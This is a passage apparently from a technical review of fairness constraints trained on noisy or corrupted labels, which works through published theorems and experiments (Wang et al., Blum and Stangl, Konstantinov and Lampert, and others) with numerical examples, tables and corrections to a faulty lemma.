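When groups differ, as most do, a shared rule can have a true gap too. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the example from the previous section, in which the measured true positive rate is 50% in both groups but the true rates are 50% and 67%. Whether the constraint caused the gap depends on what the classifier would have done without it.

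The example has four types of applicant. Group A has 100 of each type, and only types 3 and 4 are qualified. Group B has 300 applicants of type 1, who are unqualified, and 100 of each other type, who are all qualified. Type 2 applicants are thus qualified in group B but not in group A. In group B, a quarter of the labels for each type are wrong.

Without a constraint, a shared rule accepts types 3 and 4. It rejects type 2 because the combined records for that type show 75 positives and 125 negatives. The rule's measured true positive rate is 100% in group A and 50% in group B. To close this gap with the least loss of measured accuracy, the constrained rule accepts types 2 and 4 and rejects types 1 and 3. People of type 3 are qualified in both groups, but people of type 2 are qualified only in group B.

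Wang and colleagues compare this result with separate rules for each group, which are perfect when trained without a constraint. The table adds the two comparisons missing from their example, with all rates measured on true labels.

| Rule | TPR, A | TPR, B | True TPR gap | FPR, A | FPR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, unconstrained | 100% | 67% | 33 points | 0 | 0 |
| Shared, equal opportunity | 50% | 67% | 17 points | 50% | 0 |
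| Separate, unconstrained | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate, equal opportunity | 75% | 100% | 25 points | 0 | 0 |

The constraint halves the true gap in the true positive rate compared with the unconstrained shared rule, so the classifier is fairer on the lender's chosen measure. But group A is now the one at a disadvantage. The constraint also creates a 50-point gap in the false positive rate and cuts accuracy in group A from 100% to 50%. Group B gains nothing, since its true positive rate and accuracy don't change.

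Wang and colleagues write that the constraint might make everyone worse off. That is true only in comparison with separate rules, and part of the loss comes from sharing one rule between groups in which type 2 means different things. In the like-for-like comparison, between the two separate rules, the constraint creates a true gap of 25 points where there was none, just as in the lender example.

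In another example from the same paper, the harm comes from heavy label noise rather than from the constraint. In group B, 70% of unqualified members are wrongly recorded as positive, and all other labels are correct. Wang and colleagues say the best rule with equal measured true positive rates is a shared one that accepts half of each group's recorded positives and is right about only half of group A. But accepting everyone also equalises those rates, at 100%, and makes 110 errors against the recorded labels instead of 250. Unconstrained training on the combined records would also accept everyone, and so would also be right about half of group A.

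### A faulty lemma and the theorems built on it

The paper's general theorems depend on Lemma 1, the formula from the previous section that gives a perfect classifier a true positive rate of 68% instead of 100%. This error matters because the theorems are meant to give the exact size of the true gap.

The lemma assumes that the true label adds no information about the classifier's decision once the recorded label is known, which conflicts with the paper's own noise model. The noise model makes errors random within each group and true label, so the classifier accepts qualified people equally often whether their records are positive or negative. The lemma's assumption implies that, among people with negative records, the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often. Both can be true only if it accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often whatever their records,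 so the lemma is correct only for classifiers that are useless for telling them apart.

Wang and colleagues describe the lemma as an extension of a result by Menon and colleagues. But Menon and colleagues' work already contains the correct mixing formula, and Fogliato and colleagues credit them for it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) also derives the correct version.

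Theorem 1 still holds. Its published proof uses the faulty step, but the correct formula gives the same conclusion in one line, as shown above.

Theorem 2 states that if the flip rates are the same in every group, then equalised odds on the recorded labels ensures equal true positive rates on the true ones. This needs a further condition, equal base rates. To see why, rearrange the correct formulas:

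true TPR = measured TPR + [a / (1 − a − b)] × (measured TPR − measured FPR)

If a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the record, both measured rates are the same in each group, and only the factor in square brackets can differ. The true gap is therefore

true TPR gap = |measured TPR − measured FPR| × the difference between the groups in a / (1 − a − b)

Equal flip rates make this difference zero only if the base rates match. In the previous section's example of a hidden gap, with 20% of labels wrong in both groups, the factor is 0.33 in group A and 1.13 in group B. Multiplying the difference of 0.80 by the 30 points between the measured rates gives the true gap of 24 points, though by Theorem 2 the gap should be zero.

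Under Theorem 3, when flip rates differ between groups, the true gap is |measured TPR − measured FPR| times the difference in e⁺. In the lender example under equalised odds, the measured rates are 80% and 20%, so the theorem gives a true gap of 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 points. The corrected formula gives the actual gap of 20 points, because the factor is 0 in group A and 0.2/0.6 in group B.

The theorem also blames the wrong kind of label error. In terms of flip rates, with π for the true base rate and ρ for the recorded one, the factor is

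a / (1 − a − b) = e⁻(1 − ρ) / [π(1 − e⁺ − e⁻)]

If the record's only errors are missed positives, e⁻ is zero and so is the factor. Such errors distort only the false positive rates, but Theorem 3 still predicts unequal true positive rates whenever the record misses more positives in one group than in the other. The corresponding factor for false positive rates is b / (1 − a − b), which depends on missed positives in the same way.

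The main conclusion of Theorem 3 is that a useful classifier cannot satisfy equalised odds on both the recorded and the true labels when the flip rates differ between groups. This holds if the groups have equal base rates. Otherwise there are exceptions, because different flip rates can produce the same contamination. Take two groups of 100 people. In the first, 50 are qualified and both flip rates are 20%, so a and b are both 20%. In the second, 32 are qualified, but 16 of them are recorded as unqualified, and 4 of the 68 unqualified people are recorded as qualified. The flip rates are therefore 50% and 6%, but 4 of the 20 recorded positives and 16 of the 80 recorded negatives are wrong, so a and b are again 20%. Any classifier that satisfies equalised odds on these recorded labels also satisfies it on the true ones.

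Wang and colleagues warn that a model that fits the recorded labels better will have a larger true gap. The corrected formula supports this warning, since the gap still grows with the distance between the two measured rates. Better features or a better algorithm can therefore increase the unfairness that a constraint hides.

*GFLC* (2025), which proposes a method for correcting labels, cites Wang and colleagues for the claim that label noise can make some fairness-aware algorithms more biased than ordinary ones. The lender example proves this, without relying on the lemma, for group-aware rules. It does not show that a constraint on noisy labels will usually make a classifier more biased.

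### Scores that mean different things in different groups

Many tools return a score instead of a yes or no, and users want the same score to mean the same risk for everyone. Formally, *group sufficiency* requires that among people with a given score, the same share of each group is truly positive. It is slightly weaker than calibration within each group, which also requires that share to equal the score.

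*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves that enforcing group sufficiency on recorded labels generally breaks it on the true ones if the flip rates differ between groups. One of its motivating cases is heart disease, which doctors miss more often in women than in men. Suppose that doctors miss 30% of cases in women and 10% in men and never diagnose a healthy person, and that a hospital's risk score satisfies group sufficiency on the diagnoses. Suppose also that among patients with a certain score, 35% of the women and 35% of the men have a diagnosis. The previous section's correction for base rates also works among people with the same score. For a recorded share r, it gives a true share of (r − e⁻) / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻), which is 50% for the women and 39% for the men. A doctor who treats everyone above a fixed score would therefore require a higher risk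 of heart disease to treat a woman than to treat a man.

Although the abstract states that miscalibration follows "necessarily", Zhang and colleagues list exceptions in the paper. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, these exceptions are narrow. By the formula, the true share within each group is a straight-line function of r, and two different straight lines cross at most once. With the lender's noise, they cross at r = 50%, where the true share is also 50% in both groups. At r = 65%, the true shares are 65% in group A and 75% in group B. If a score sorts members of both groups into several levels of risk, the groups' true shares will therefore differ at some of those levels.

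Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the violation. It compares each group with the whole population and uses one set of average flip rates for everyone. Strictly, those averages apply at every score only if, among people with the same true label, the mix of groups does not vary with score. Comparing two groups directly does not require this condition.

If the flip rates are equal across groups, group sufficiency on the recorded labels carries over to the true labels, whatever the base rates. Group sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same share of positive recorded labels in each group, and equal flip rates turn equal recorded shares into equal true shares. Equalised odds instead compares people with the same recorded label, and the chance that a recorded label is correct depends on the group's base rate.

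This proof supports a weaker criticism of constraints than the lender example does. It shows that enforcing sufficiency on the recorded diagnoses fails to repair the score, but not that it makes the score worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training tends to produce group sufficiency on whatever labels it receives, even without a constraint, so an unconstrained score trained on the same diagnoses would tend to have the same defect.

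### When someone corrupts the data deliberately

The results so far assume that errors are random within each group and true label. Other work assumes the worst possible errors. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021), an adversary controls a randomly chosen share α of the training records, knows the true distribution and the learning algorithm, and can replace those records with anything, including false features and false group membership. This covers far more than label noise, and Konstantinov and Lampert adopt it because a guarantee against such an adversary would also hold for every milder kind of error.

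They prove that no algorithm can offer one for every set of candidate classifiers. For any algorithm, there is a situation in which, with probability at least one half, its classifier exceeds the demographic parity gap of a better available one by at least

α / [2P(1 − P)(1 − α)]

where P is the smaller group's share of the population and the excess is capped at 100 points. If 1% of the records are corrupt and the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, this is 5.6 points. If it makes up 2%, the figure is 26 points. More data does not help. For equal opportunity, the bound depends on the share of the population that is both in the smaller group and truly positive, which is smaller still. Konstantinov and Lampert also construct algorithms that match these limits up to a constant factor when data are plentiful.

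The proof constructs two worlds that differ only in two rare types of person, A and B. In the first world, A consists of qualified members of the minority and B of unqualified members of the majority. In the second, it is the other way around. The adversary plants records from the other world until the two datasets look the same. The algorithm has to choose a classifier that accepts either A or B, and either choice is wrong in one of the worlds.

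The headline bound does not show how extreme this construction is. With 1% corruption and a 10% minority, both classifiers accept nearly all of the majority. The better one accepts about 5% of the minority and the worse one accepts none, so their parity gaps are about 94 and 100 points. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but its proof uses a case that a developer would already consider unfair.

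A variant of the result is more worrying in practice because the adversary can add an excess parity gap of at least α/(2P), which is 5 points with a 10% minority, while leaving the classifier with the best possible accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that such a model could go unnoticed for a long time, particularly where privacy rules keep group membership out of the system.

These theorems apply to every learning algorithm, with or without a fairness constraint, so they do not show that constraints cause the harm. Blum and colleagues come closer to answering that question by requiring the classifier to satisfy a constraint exactly on the corrupted data. They then ask how much less accurate it is on the true data than the best classifier that is fair on that data. They also let the algorithm replace its classifier's decision with a coin toss for a random share of people in each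 group, which reduces the adversary's advantage.

| Constraint | Worst-case loss of accuracy | Order of magnitude at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proportional to α | 1% |
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α | 1% |
| Calibration within each group | Proportional to α | 1% |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α | 10% |
| Equalised odds | Does not shrink with α | Up to half of all decisions |

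(The result for calibration assumes that the algorithm may redefine its score levels after the corruption.)

For demographic parity, the algorithm can start from the best fair classifier. The adversary can shift a group's apparent acceptance rate only by adding or replacing records, and overriding a few decisions at random makes the groups' rates equal again. At 1% corruption, this changes at most about 2% of decisions.

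Equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on the recorded positives, who may be few. Suppose group B is 10% of the population, half of each group is qualified, and a perfect classifier is available. The adversary plants 1% of the records, giving them the features of unqualified members of group B and positive labels. These make up 17% of the group's recorded positives. To equalise the measured true positive rates, the algorithm can reject 17% of the qualified people in group A, who are 7.6% of the population, or accept every unqualified person in group B, who are 5%. The second option causes fewer errors, so corrupting 1% of the records leads to wrong decisions about 5% of people. The algorithm also switches to this option in the lender example when group B is small.

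Equalised odds performs worst, because bad labels in a tiny group can make half the decisions about everyone else wrong. Suppose group B is 1% of the population, and the adversary adds a copy of each of its members with the opposite label. No classifier can then separate the group's recorded positives from its recorded negatives, so any classifier's measured true and false positive rates in group B are equal. The constraint makes them equal in group A as well. If half of group A is qualified, half of the decisions about it are wrong. This is the lender example with the noise in group B raised from 20% to 50%.

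## Proofs that a fairness constraint can undo the effect of wrong labels

In the lender example, ordinary training found the perfect classifier despite the wrong labels, and adding the constraint made it worse. But labels can be wrong so often that ordinary training fails. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an equal opportunity constraint can then restore exactly the classifier that correct labels would have produced.

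### The model

Each group has a boundary in its features, and the same share of each group lies above it. People above the boundary are truly positive with probability 1 − η and people below it with probability η, where η is less than one half. The η arises because features don't fully determine outcomes, and is separate from label noise. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts everyone above the boundary, rejects everyone below it, and is wrong about a share η of people.

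The boundary may lie in a different place for each group, so the classifier needs to know a person's group or be able to infer it from the features. Because η and the share above the boundary are the same in both groups, so are the base rates. Group A's records are correct. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and its records can go wrong in two ways:

- *Labeling bias*: a true positive has a negative record with probability ν. This is group B's flip rate e⁺, and e⁻ is zero.
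- *Under-representation*: a true positive appears in the training data only with probability β₊, and a true negative only with probability β₋.

Both happen at random among people with the same true label, and the training data are unlimited.

Suppose that η is one third, each group has 300 people with half above the boundary, and 40% of group B's true positives are recorded as negative.

| | A, above | A, below | B, above | B, below |
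|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Truly positive | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Positive record | 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Negative record | 50 | 100 | 90 | 120 |

Two thirds of the people above group B's boundary are truly positive, but only 40% are labeled positive, so unconstrained training rejects all of group B. Under-representation can have the same effect. If every label is correct but only a third of group B's true positives appear in the data, 33 positives and 50 negatives remain above the boundary, so the share labeled positive is again 40%.

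### Why equal opportunity restores the right classifier

The right classifier accepts 100 of group A's 150 recorded positives and 60 of group B's 90, or 67% of each. It satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels because random flips remove the same fraction of positives on both sides of the boundary. Rejecting all of group B violates the constraint, because the measured true positive rates are then 67% for group A and zero for group B.

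| Rule | Equal measured TPRs? | Recorded errors | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule in A, reject all of B | No | 190 | 250 |
| Right rule in both groups | Yes | 220 | 200 |
| Reject everyone | Yes | 240 | 300 |
| Accept everyone | Yes | 360 | 300 |

Without the constraint, the algorithm chooses the first rule because it has the fewest recorded errors. With the constraint, it chooses the second, and true errors fall from 250 to 200. The algorithm could then reject everyone in group B only if it also rejected everyone in group A, which would add many recorded errors because group A's records are correct.

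The proof shows that no other rule can do better. A rule can differ from the right classifier by rejecting some people above the boundary, accepting some below it, or both. If it does both within a group, reducing the two together while keeping the measured true positive rate fixed lowers the number of recorded errors. The best rule therefore does at most one of them in each group. Equal opportunity then forces the departure from the right classifier to be the same size in both groups. Recorded errors change linearly with that size, so the best rule is at one extreme, where it is the right classifier, rejects everyone or accepts everyone.

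The right classifier has the fewest recorded errors of the three exactly when two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first requires that, in the two groups combined, people above their boundaries have more positive records than negative ones. In the example they have 160 and 140. The second requires more negative than positive records below the boundaries. If nobody is missing from the data, the second always holds and the first simplifies to

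ν < (1/r) × (1 − 2η) / [2(1 − η)]

Without the factor 1/r, this is the condition for unconstrained training to succeed. The constraint therefore multiplies the highest flip rate at which training succeeds by 1/r. When η is one third, unconstrained training fails once more than 25% of group B's positives are labeled negative. The constraint raises this limit to 50% if the groups are equal in size. If group B is a quarter of the population or less, constrained training succeeds at any flip rate below 100%.

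The constraint can also increase the number of true errors. With 40% of positives missed, the condition fails if group B makes up more than 62.5% of the population. Suppose group B has 600 people and group A still has 300. Unconstrained training makes 400 true errors. Constrained training makes 450, because it satisfies equal opportunity by rejecting everyone in both groups.

The theorem also assumes that the two groups have equal base rates, which the developer cannot check from the record. The data would look exactly the same if every label in the table were correct and people above group B's boundary really had only a 40% chance of being positive. Rejecting all of group B would then be the most accurate choice. The constraint would still equalise the true positive rates, but it would add 30 true errors rather than correct a mistake. The assumption of equal base rates rules this case out.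 Blum and Stangl defend it for some alleged crimes, where arrest rates differ greatly between groups although the groups offend at similar rates.

### Equalised odds and demographic parity

Equalised odds fails under labeling bias because the right classifier no longer satisfies it when measured against the recorded labels. In the example, the classifier correctly accepts 40 people in group B who were wrongly labeled negative, and these count as false positives. Its measured false positive rate is 33% in group A (50 out of 150) and 43% in group B (90 out of 210).

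A constraint that fails to restore the right classifier can still reduce errors and unfairness. If the algorithm may randomise, the best rule under equalised odds treats group B correctly and raises group A's false positive rate to 43% by swapping some people above its boundary for people below it. This rule makes about 214 true errors, compared with 250 without a constraint. The true gap in the true positive rate falls from 67 points to zero, and that in the false positive rate from 33 points to 10.

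Equalised odds works as well as equal opportunity when the only problem is under-representation. The people who remain in the data have correct labels and are a random sample of those with the same true label, so the right classifier's true positive and false positive rates are unchanged.

Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Suppose that the features determine the outcome exactly, that half of each group is positive, and that half of group B's positives are missing from the data. The right classifier accepts half of group A but only a third of the people who remain in group B, so it fails demographic parity on those data. Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity has similar limitations under labeling bias, but their example depends on people missing from the data, and flipping a label removes nobody. In the main example, the right classifier accepts 150 of 300 people in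 each group, and demographic parity restores it just as equal opportunity does.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* gives a general condition for demographic parity. When the only bias is flipped labels, the condition reduces to the inequality above. With under-representation, it contradicts Blum and Stangl's example. The proof of the condition assumes that group B's acceptance rate is the same in the biased data as in the population, which is true for flips but not when positives are missing from the data.

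Blum and Stangl also examine a simpler remedy, which gives group B's recorded positives extra weight until positives make up the same share of group B as of group A. In the example, the weight is 7/3. The 60 positive records above the boundary then count as 140 against 90 negative ones, and the 30 below count as 70 against 120, so ordinary training finds the right rule. Reweighting corrects flipped labels whatever the sizes of the groups, but it can fail when both kinds of bias occur together. Suppose a quarter of group B is truly positive, half of those have negative records, and two thirds of the true negatives are missing. A quarter of the remaining records are then still positive. The shares already match, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half the records above the boundary are wrong. Equal opportunity still restores the right classifier here.

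### Relaxing the assumptions

The model unrealistically gives everyone above the boundary the same chance of being positive. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* lets the probability of being truly positive vary from person to person. The biases change the recorded probabilities in group B but not their order, so the best constrained rule is still a cutoff on the true probability in each group. This rule matches the right classifier if nobody's true probability lies between their group's cutoff and 50%.

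The paper first lets η vary from person to person up to some maximum below one half. The same two inequalities, with the maximum in place of η, then guarantee recovery. The paper treats equal opportunity as a consequence of equal base rates and equal shares above the boundary, but it no longer follows from them once η varies. Suppose half of each group lies above the boundary, and η is zero in group A and 20% in group B. Both base rates are 50%, but the true positive rates of the right classifier are 100% and 80%. The theorem therefore needs equal opportunity as a separate assumption.

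Real data usually include borderline people, whose probabilities are close to 50%. The paper deals with them through a classifier that may abstain at a cost. It claims that if this classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides about, constrained training on the biased data will agree with all of its decisions. The proof reuses a step that assumes there are no borderline people, and a counterexample exists even when every label is correct:

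- Group A is 99% of the population. In it, 40% of people are certain to be positive, 40% have a 20% chance and 20% have a 60% chance.
- In group B, half are certain to be positive and half have a 20% chance.

With an abstention cost of 0.3, the abstaining classifier accepts people who are certain to be positive, rejects those with a 20% chance and abstains on the rest. Among the people it decides about, the true positive rate is 83% in both groups. A classifier that has to decide about everyone does best to accept group A's borderline members, which raises that group's rate to 87%. Because group B is tiny, the way to match this rate with the fewest extra errors is to accept a fifth of its members who have a 20% chance, all of whom the abstaining classifier rejects. A guarantee of this kind therefore also needs a condition on how borderline people are distributed between the groups.

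Another theorem covers developers who can choose only from a limited set of classifiers, such as linear ones. It requires the best classifier in the set to satisfy equal opportunity and to remain the best when the probabilities shift by a small amount ε. If flipped labels are the only bias, the theorem's conditions reduce to rν ≤ ε. With groups of equal size and 40% of group B's positives missed, the best classifier would have to remain the best under a shift of 0.2, which is a demanding requirement.

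The paper also considers repeated bias, as when records pass through several flawed stages. If each stage misses 10% of the remaining positives, 47% of the original positives are missing after six stages and 52% after seven. With groups of equal size and η at one third, equal opportunity restores the right classifier after six stages but not after seven.

### Scores without a gap in the middle

Liao and Naghizadeh allow borderline people and unequal base rates from the start. In their model, a firm sets a score cutoff for each group, and a higher score always means a higher chance of being qualified. The firm gains from accepting qualified people and loses from accepting unqualified ones. Group B is disadvantaged, and its members are no more likely to be qualified than members of group A with the same score.

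Their first proposition compares training on wrong labels with training on correct labels under the same fairness constraint, assuming that the record misses a fixed share of group B's qualified members. The wrong labels raise the cutoffs for both groups under demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The firm's payoff falls or stays the same under the first two constraints, which still hold on the correct labels despite these errors. Under equal false positive rates, the payoff may rise or fall, because the wrong labels change which pairs of cutoffs appear to satisfy the constraint, and some of the new pairs are more profitable.

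The falling payoff seems to conflict with Blum and Stangl's theorem, in which a constraint improves accuracy, but the comparisons differ. Suppose that two equally large groups have the same distribution of scores, that people's chances of being qualified are spread evenly between zero and 100%, and that both kinds of error cost the same. The record misses 40% of group B's qualified members. Liao and Naghizadeh's formulas then give these cutoffs, expressed as a person's true chance of being qualified:

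| Training | Cutoff, A | Cutoff, B | TPR, A | TPR, B | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong labels, no constraint | 50% | 83% | 75% | 31% | 69% |
| Wrong labels, equal opportunity or demographic parity | 62.5% | 62.5% | 61% | 61% | 73% |

The constraint recovers most of the lost accuracy and closes the true gap, but it lowers group A's true positive rate from 75% to 61%, although all of group A's labels are correct. Blum and Stangl's classifier avoids this loss only because nobody in their model has a probability between one third and two thirds. With the same flip rate and equal groups, the constrained cutoff there is also 62.5%, and raising the cutoff from 50% to that level changes no decisions.

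The two constraints give the same cutoffs here because the groups are identical. When the groups differ, equal opportunity can be less sensitive to wrong labels. In the formulas, group B's records influence the cutoffs in proportion to the group's share of all people under demographic parity, but in proportion to its share of recorded positives under equal opportunity. If few members of group B are qualified, the group's faulty records therefore have less influence on the cutoffs under equal opportunity.

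An appendix to the paper covers the opposite error, in which the record marks some unqualified members of group A as qualified. It states that the cutoffs also rise in this case. But they must fall under its formula for demographic parity, because group A's recorded chances are too high. The firm therefore accepts too many people from both groups.

Demographic parity is the most reliable constraint when labels are wrong, because it holds under both kinds of error. Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates each hold under only one kind, and equalised odds generally holds under neither. This ranking covers only whether the parity holds, not how far the cutoffs move or whether the parity is worth having.

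The ranking also does not hold when the features are wrong instead of the labels. Liao and Naghizadeh's second proposition covers scores that make members of group B look less likely to be qualified than they are. All three kinds of parity can then fail, including demographic parity. True positive rates stay equal if the scores of qualified people are accurate, and false positive rates stay equal if the scores of unqualified people are accurate. Suppose that two groups are identical, but old files understate group B's scores by 5 points. A developer who wants equal acceptance rates will set group B's cutoff 5 points lower. If the firm later measures scores correctly, it will accept members of group B too often. If new scores contain the same error, the lower cutoff is correct and acceptance rates stay equal.

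### Why the proofs of harm and benefit do not conflict

Two facts determine whether a constraint helps: whether the wrong labels have misled unconstrained training, and whether the correct classifier satisfies the constraint on the recorded labels. In the lender example, 20% of group B's labels were wrong in each direction. These errors were too few to mislead training, but the false positive labels made the correct classifier fail equal opportunity. In Blum and Stangl's example, the errors mislead training, and the correct classifier satisfies the constraint.

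Changing the lender's errors shows the effect of each fact separately. In every variant, the groups are the same size, half of each group is qualified, and the features determine who is qualified.

If the record misses 20% of group B's qualified members and contains no false positives, unconstrained training produces a perfect classifier that already satisfies equal opportunity, so the constraint changes nothing. If the record misses 60% instead, unconstrained training produces a classifier that rejects all of group B, and adding the constraint restores the perfect classifier.

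Suppose the only errors are positive records for unqualified members of group B. If 20% of those members have positive records, the perfect classifier has a measured true positive rate of 83% in group B. Equal opportunity lowers group A's rate to match, creating a true gap of 17 points. If 60% do, unconstrained training accepts everyone in group B. Equal opportunity does not help, because the measured true positive rates are already 100% in both groups. Requiring equal false positive rates would restore the perfect classifier, by Blum and Stangl's theorem with the two outcomes swapped.

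The effect of the constraint also depends on whether the rule can use group membership. If the groups are identical, a group-blind rule trained on both groups together already benefits from group A's correct records. It finds the right classifier under the same condition on ν as a group-aware rule with equal opportunity, and adding the constraint has no effect. However, Wang and colleagues proved that when one group's record contains false positives, the same constraint forces a group-blind rule to be useless. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) finds a similar result when the noise affects what the decision maker sees. If reports about one group are noisier and the rule cannot use group membership, only rules that ignore the reports satisfy equalised odds. Spreading the same total noise evenly over both groups avoids the problem.

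The table covers label errors that occur at random among examples with the same group and true label. "Repairs" means that the constraint restores the right classifier when unconstrained training produces a wrong one.

| Wrong records | Base rates | Constraint | Rule | Result on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed positives | Equal | Equal opportunity or demographic parity | Group-aware | Repairs in Blum and Stangl's model if their condition holds; with borderline people, a partial repair |
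| Missed positives | Equal | Equalised odds | Group-aware | Can leave a gap in the FPR, but may still beat no constraint |
| Missed positives | Unequal | Equal opportunity | Group-aware | Equal TPRs, but cutoffs too high in both groups |
| Missed positives | Unequal | Demographic parity | Group-aware | Equal acceptance, but cutoffs too high; rules out a perfect classifier |
| Missed positives | Equal (identical groups) | Equal opportunity | Group-blind | No effect |
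| False positives | Equal | Equal opportunity | Group-aware | Creates a gap if unconstrained training was right |
| False positives | Equal | Equal FPRs | Group-aware | Repairs under the mirror image of Blum and Stangl's condition |
| False positives in one group, with or without missed positives | Equal (identical groups) | Equal opportunity | Group-blind | No better than chance at zero tolerance |
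| Both kinds, in one group | Equal | Equal opportunity or equalised odds | Group-aware | Creates a gap if unconstrained training was right; may shrink one if it was wrong |
| Both kinds, same flip rates in both groups | Unequal | Equal opportunity or equalised odds | Group-aware | Parity on the record usually hides a true gap |

Real records rarely contain only one kind of error, but a few false positives need not cancel the constraint's benefit. In the example with 300 people in each group, the record misses 40% of group B's positives. If 10% of the group's true negatives also have positive records, unconstrained training still rejects all of group B, leaving a true gap of 67 points. The right classifier now narrowly fails equal opportunity, because its measured true positive rates are 67% in group A and 62% in group B. The constrained algorithm therefore rejects about 11 people above group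 A's boundary while treating group B correctly, which leaves a true gap of 5 points instead of 67.

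## Experiments that add label errors on purpose

Testing the proofs on realistic data requires both the true and the recorded label for each person. Few datasets contain both, so researchers usually create the errors themselves. They take an existing dataset, treat its labels as true and set part of it aside for testing. In the rest, they flip labels at chosen rates, for instance 30% of women's labels and none of men's. They then train classifiers on the altered labels and measure the true gap on the untouched ones.

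Researchers can measure how much label noise harms a constrained classifier by training it once on clean labels and once on noisy ones. To learn whether a developer would do better without the constraint, they have to instead compare a constrained and an unconstrained classifier trained on the same noisy labels.

### Wrong labels for women only

Wang and colleagues made the second comparison on the Adult dataset, 1994 US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They flipped 30% of women's training labels in each direction and left men's labels alone. They then trained one classifier without a constraint and used the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues to train another that had to have equal true positive rates.

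| True labels | Women, unconstrained | Women, constrained | Men, unconstrained | Men, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| FPR | 53.35% | 78.11% | 46.81% | 84.32% |
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for men, although all their labels were correct, and by 3.3 points for women. The accuracy gap between the groups grew from 11.2 to 15.4 points. But the true gap in the true positive rate shrank from 4.7 points to 1.8, and the gap in the false positive rate fell slightly, from 6.5 points to 6.2. The constrained classifier was fairer by the measure that the constraint targeted, but much less useful, because its false positive rates rose to about 80%.

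The published rates and accuracies are consistent only if "positive" means earning $50,000 or less. By that definition, about 89% of the women and 69% of the men are positive, and a false positive is a high earner classified as a low earner. The constrained classifier makes this mistake for 78% of high-earning women and 84% of high-earning men. Classifying every woman as a low earner would be correct for 89% of women, slightly more than the constrained classifier gets right.

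Wang and colleagues say the result illustrates their first theorem, in which the constraint forces a group-blind rule to treat positives and negatives alike. The true and false positive rates moved closer together, and among men the gap between them fell from 46 points to 14.

However, the mixing formula suggests that a constraint on low earners' true positive rates can't explain such a large change. With 30% of women's labels flipped, only 5% of the women recorded as low earners are actually high earners. The unconstrained classifier's measured rates are therefore about 95% for women and 92% for men, a gap of only 2.5 points. The constrained classifier's measured gap is no smaller.

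The figures make more sense if the algorithm was equalising the detection of high earners. Few women in the data earn more than $50,000, so 78% of the women recorded as high earners are actually low earners. By the same formula, the unconstrained classifier detects 53% of recorded high earners among men but only 13% among women, a measured gap of 41 points. For the constrained classifier, the rates are 16% and 8%. On the true labels, the gap in detecting high earners was 6.5 points in men's favour before the constraint and 6.2 points in women's favour afterwards. On this reading, the noise made a small gap look much larger, and the algorithm closed most of the measured gap by no longer detecting high-earning men.

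### The same constraint on clean and noisy labels

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues flipped labels in every group, at rates that differed between groups. They imposed equalised odds, with a tolerance of 5 points on the COMPAS data and 2 points elsewhere. The "violation" in the table is the largest difference between any two groups in the true or false positive rate, measured on the unaltered test labels. "Arrest" and "Violent" are two versions of the COMPAS data, German contains credit records, and Law contains law student records.

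| Dataset | Groups | Violation, clean training labels | Violation, noisy training labels | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.47% | 8.36% | 83.76% | 76.08% |
| Arrest | 2 | 2.27% | 2.98% | 65.16% | 60.72% |
| Arrest | 4 | 5.89% | 12.93% | 66.0% | 53.7% |
| Violent | 4 | 0.37% | 7.16% | 60.18% | 52.2% |
| German | 2 | 0.68% | 2.68% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| Law | 2 | 0.6% | 2.74% | 90.67% | 90.16% |

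In all six rows, the constrained classifier was less fair and less accurate when it learned from noisy labels. For men in Adult, the flip rates were 55% and 35%, so a truly positive man had a 45% chance of being recorded as positive and a truly negative man had a 35% chance. Noise this heavy leaves little information about the true labels. The classifier trained on these records was right 76% of the time, compared with about 75% for labeling everyone a low earner.

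A small violation can also mean that the classifier has learned little. About 70% of applicants in the German data are good credit risks, so approving everyone would satisfy equalised odds exactly and be about as accurate as the classifier trained on noisy labels.

The table shows that a fairness constraint achieves less fairness when the training labels are noisy than when they are clean. It has no unconstrained baseline, so a classifier trained on the same noisy labels without the constraint might have had a larger or smaller violation. Later work, including *GFLC*, nevertheless cites the paper for the comparison between constrained and unconstrained classifiers. The paper makes that comparison only in the Adult case study, where the gap on the constrained measure shrank.

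A further experiment in the same paper allows a rough comparison with an unconstrained classifier. Wang and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of women's labels in Adult, left men's alone and imposed equalised odds. The violation was 3.9% at 10% noise, 3.8% at 20%, 7.2% at 30% and 5.1% at 40%. The case study used the same noise as the 30% setting, and the larger of its unconstrained classifier's two gaps was 6.5 points. The constrained classifier was therefore 0.7 points less fair at that setting, and about 3 points less accurate overall. The fairness difference is too small to mean much, since the violation on noisy Adult labels had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in the main experiments.

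### How much data the recovery theorem needs

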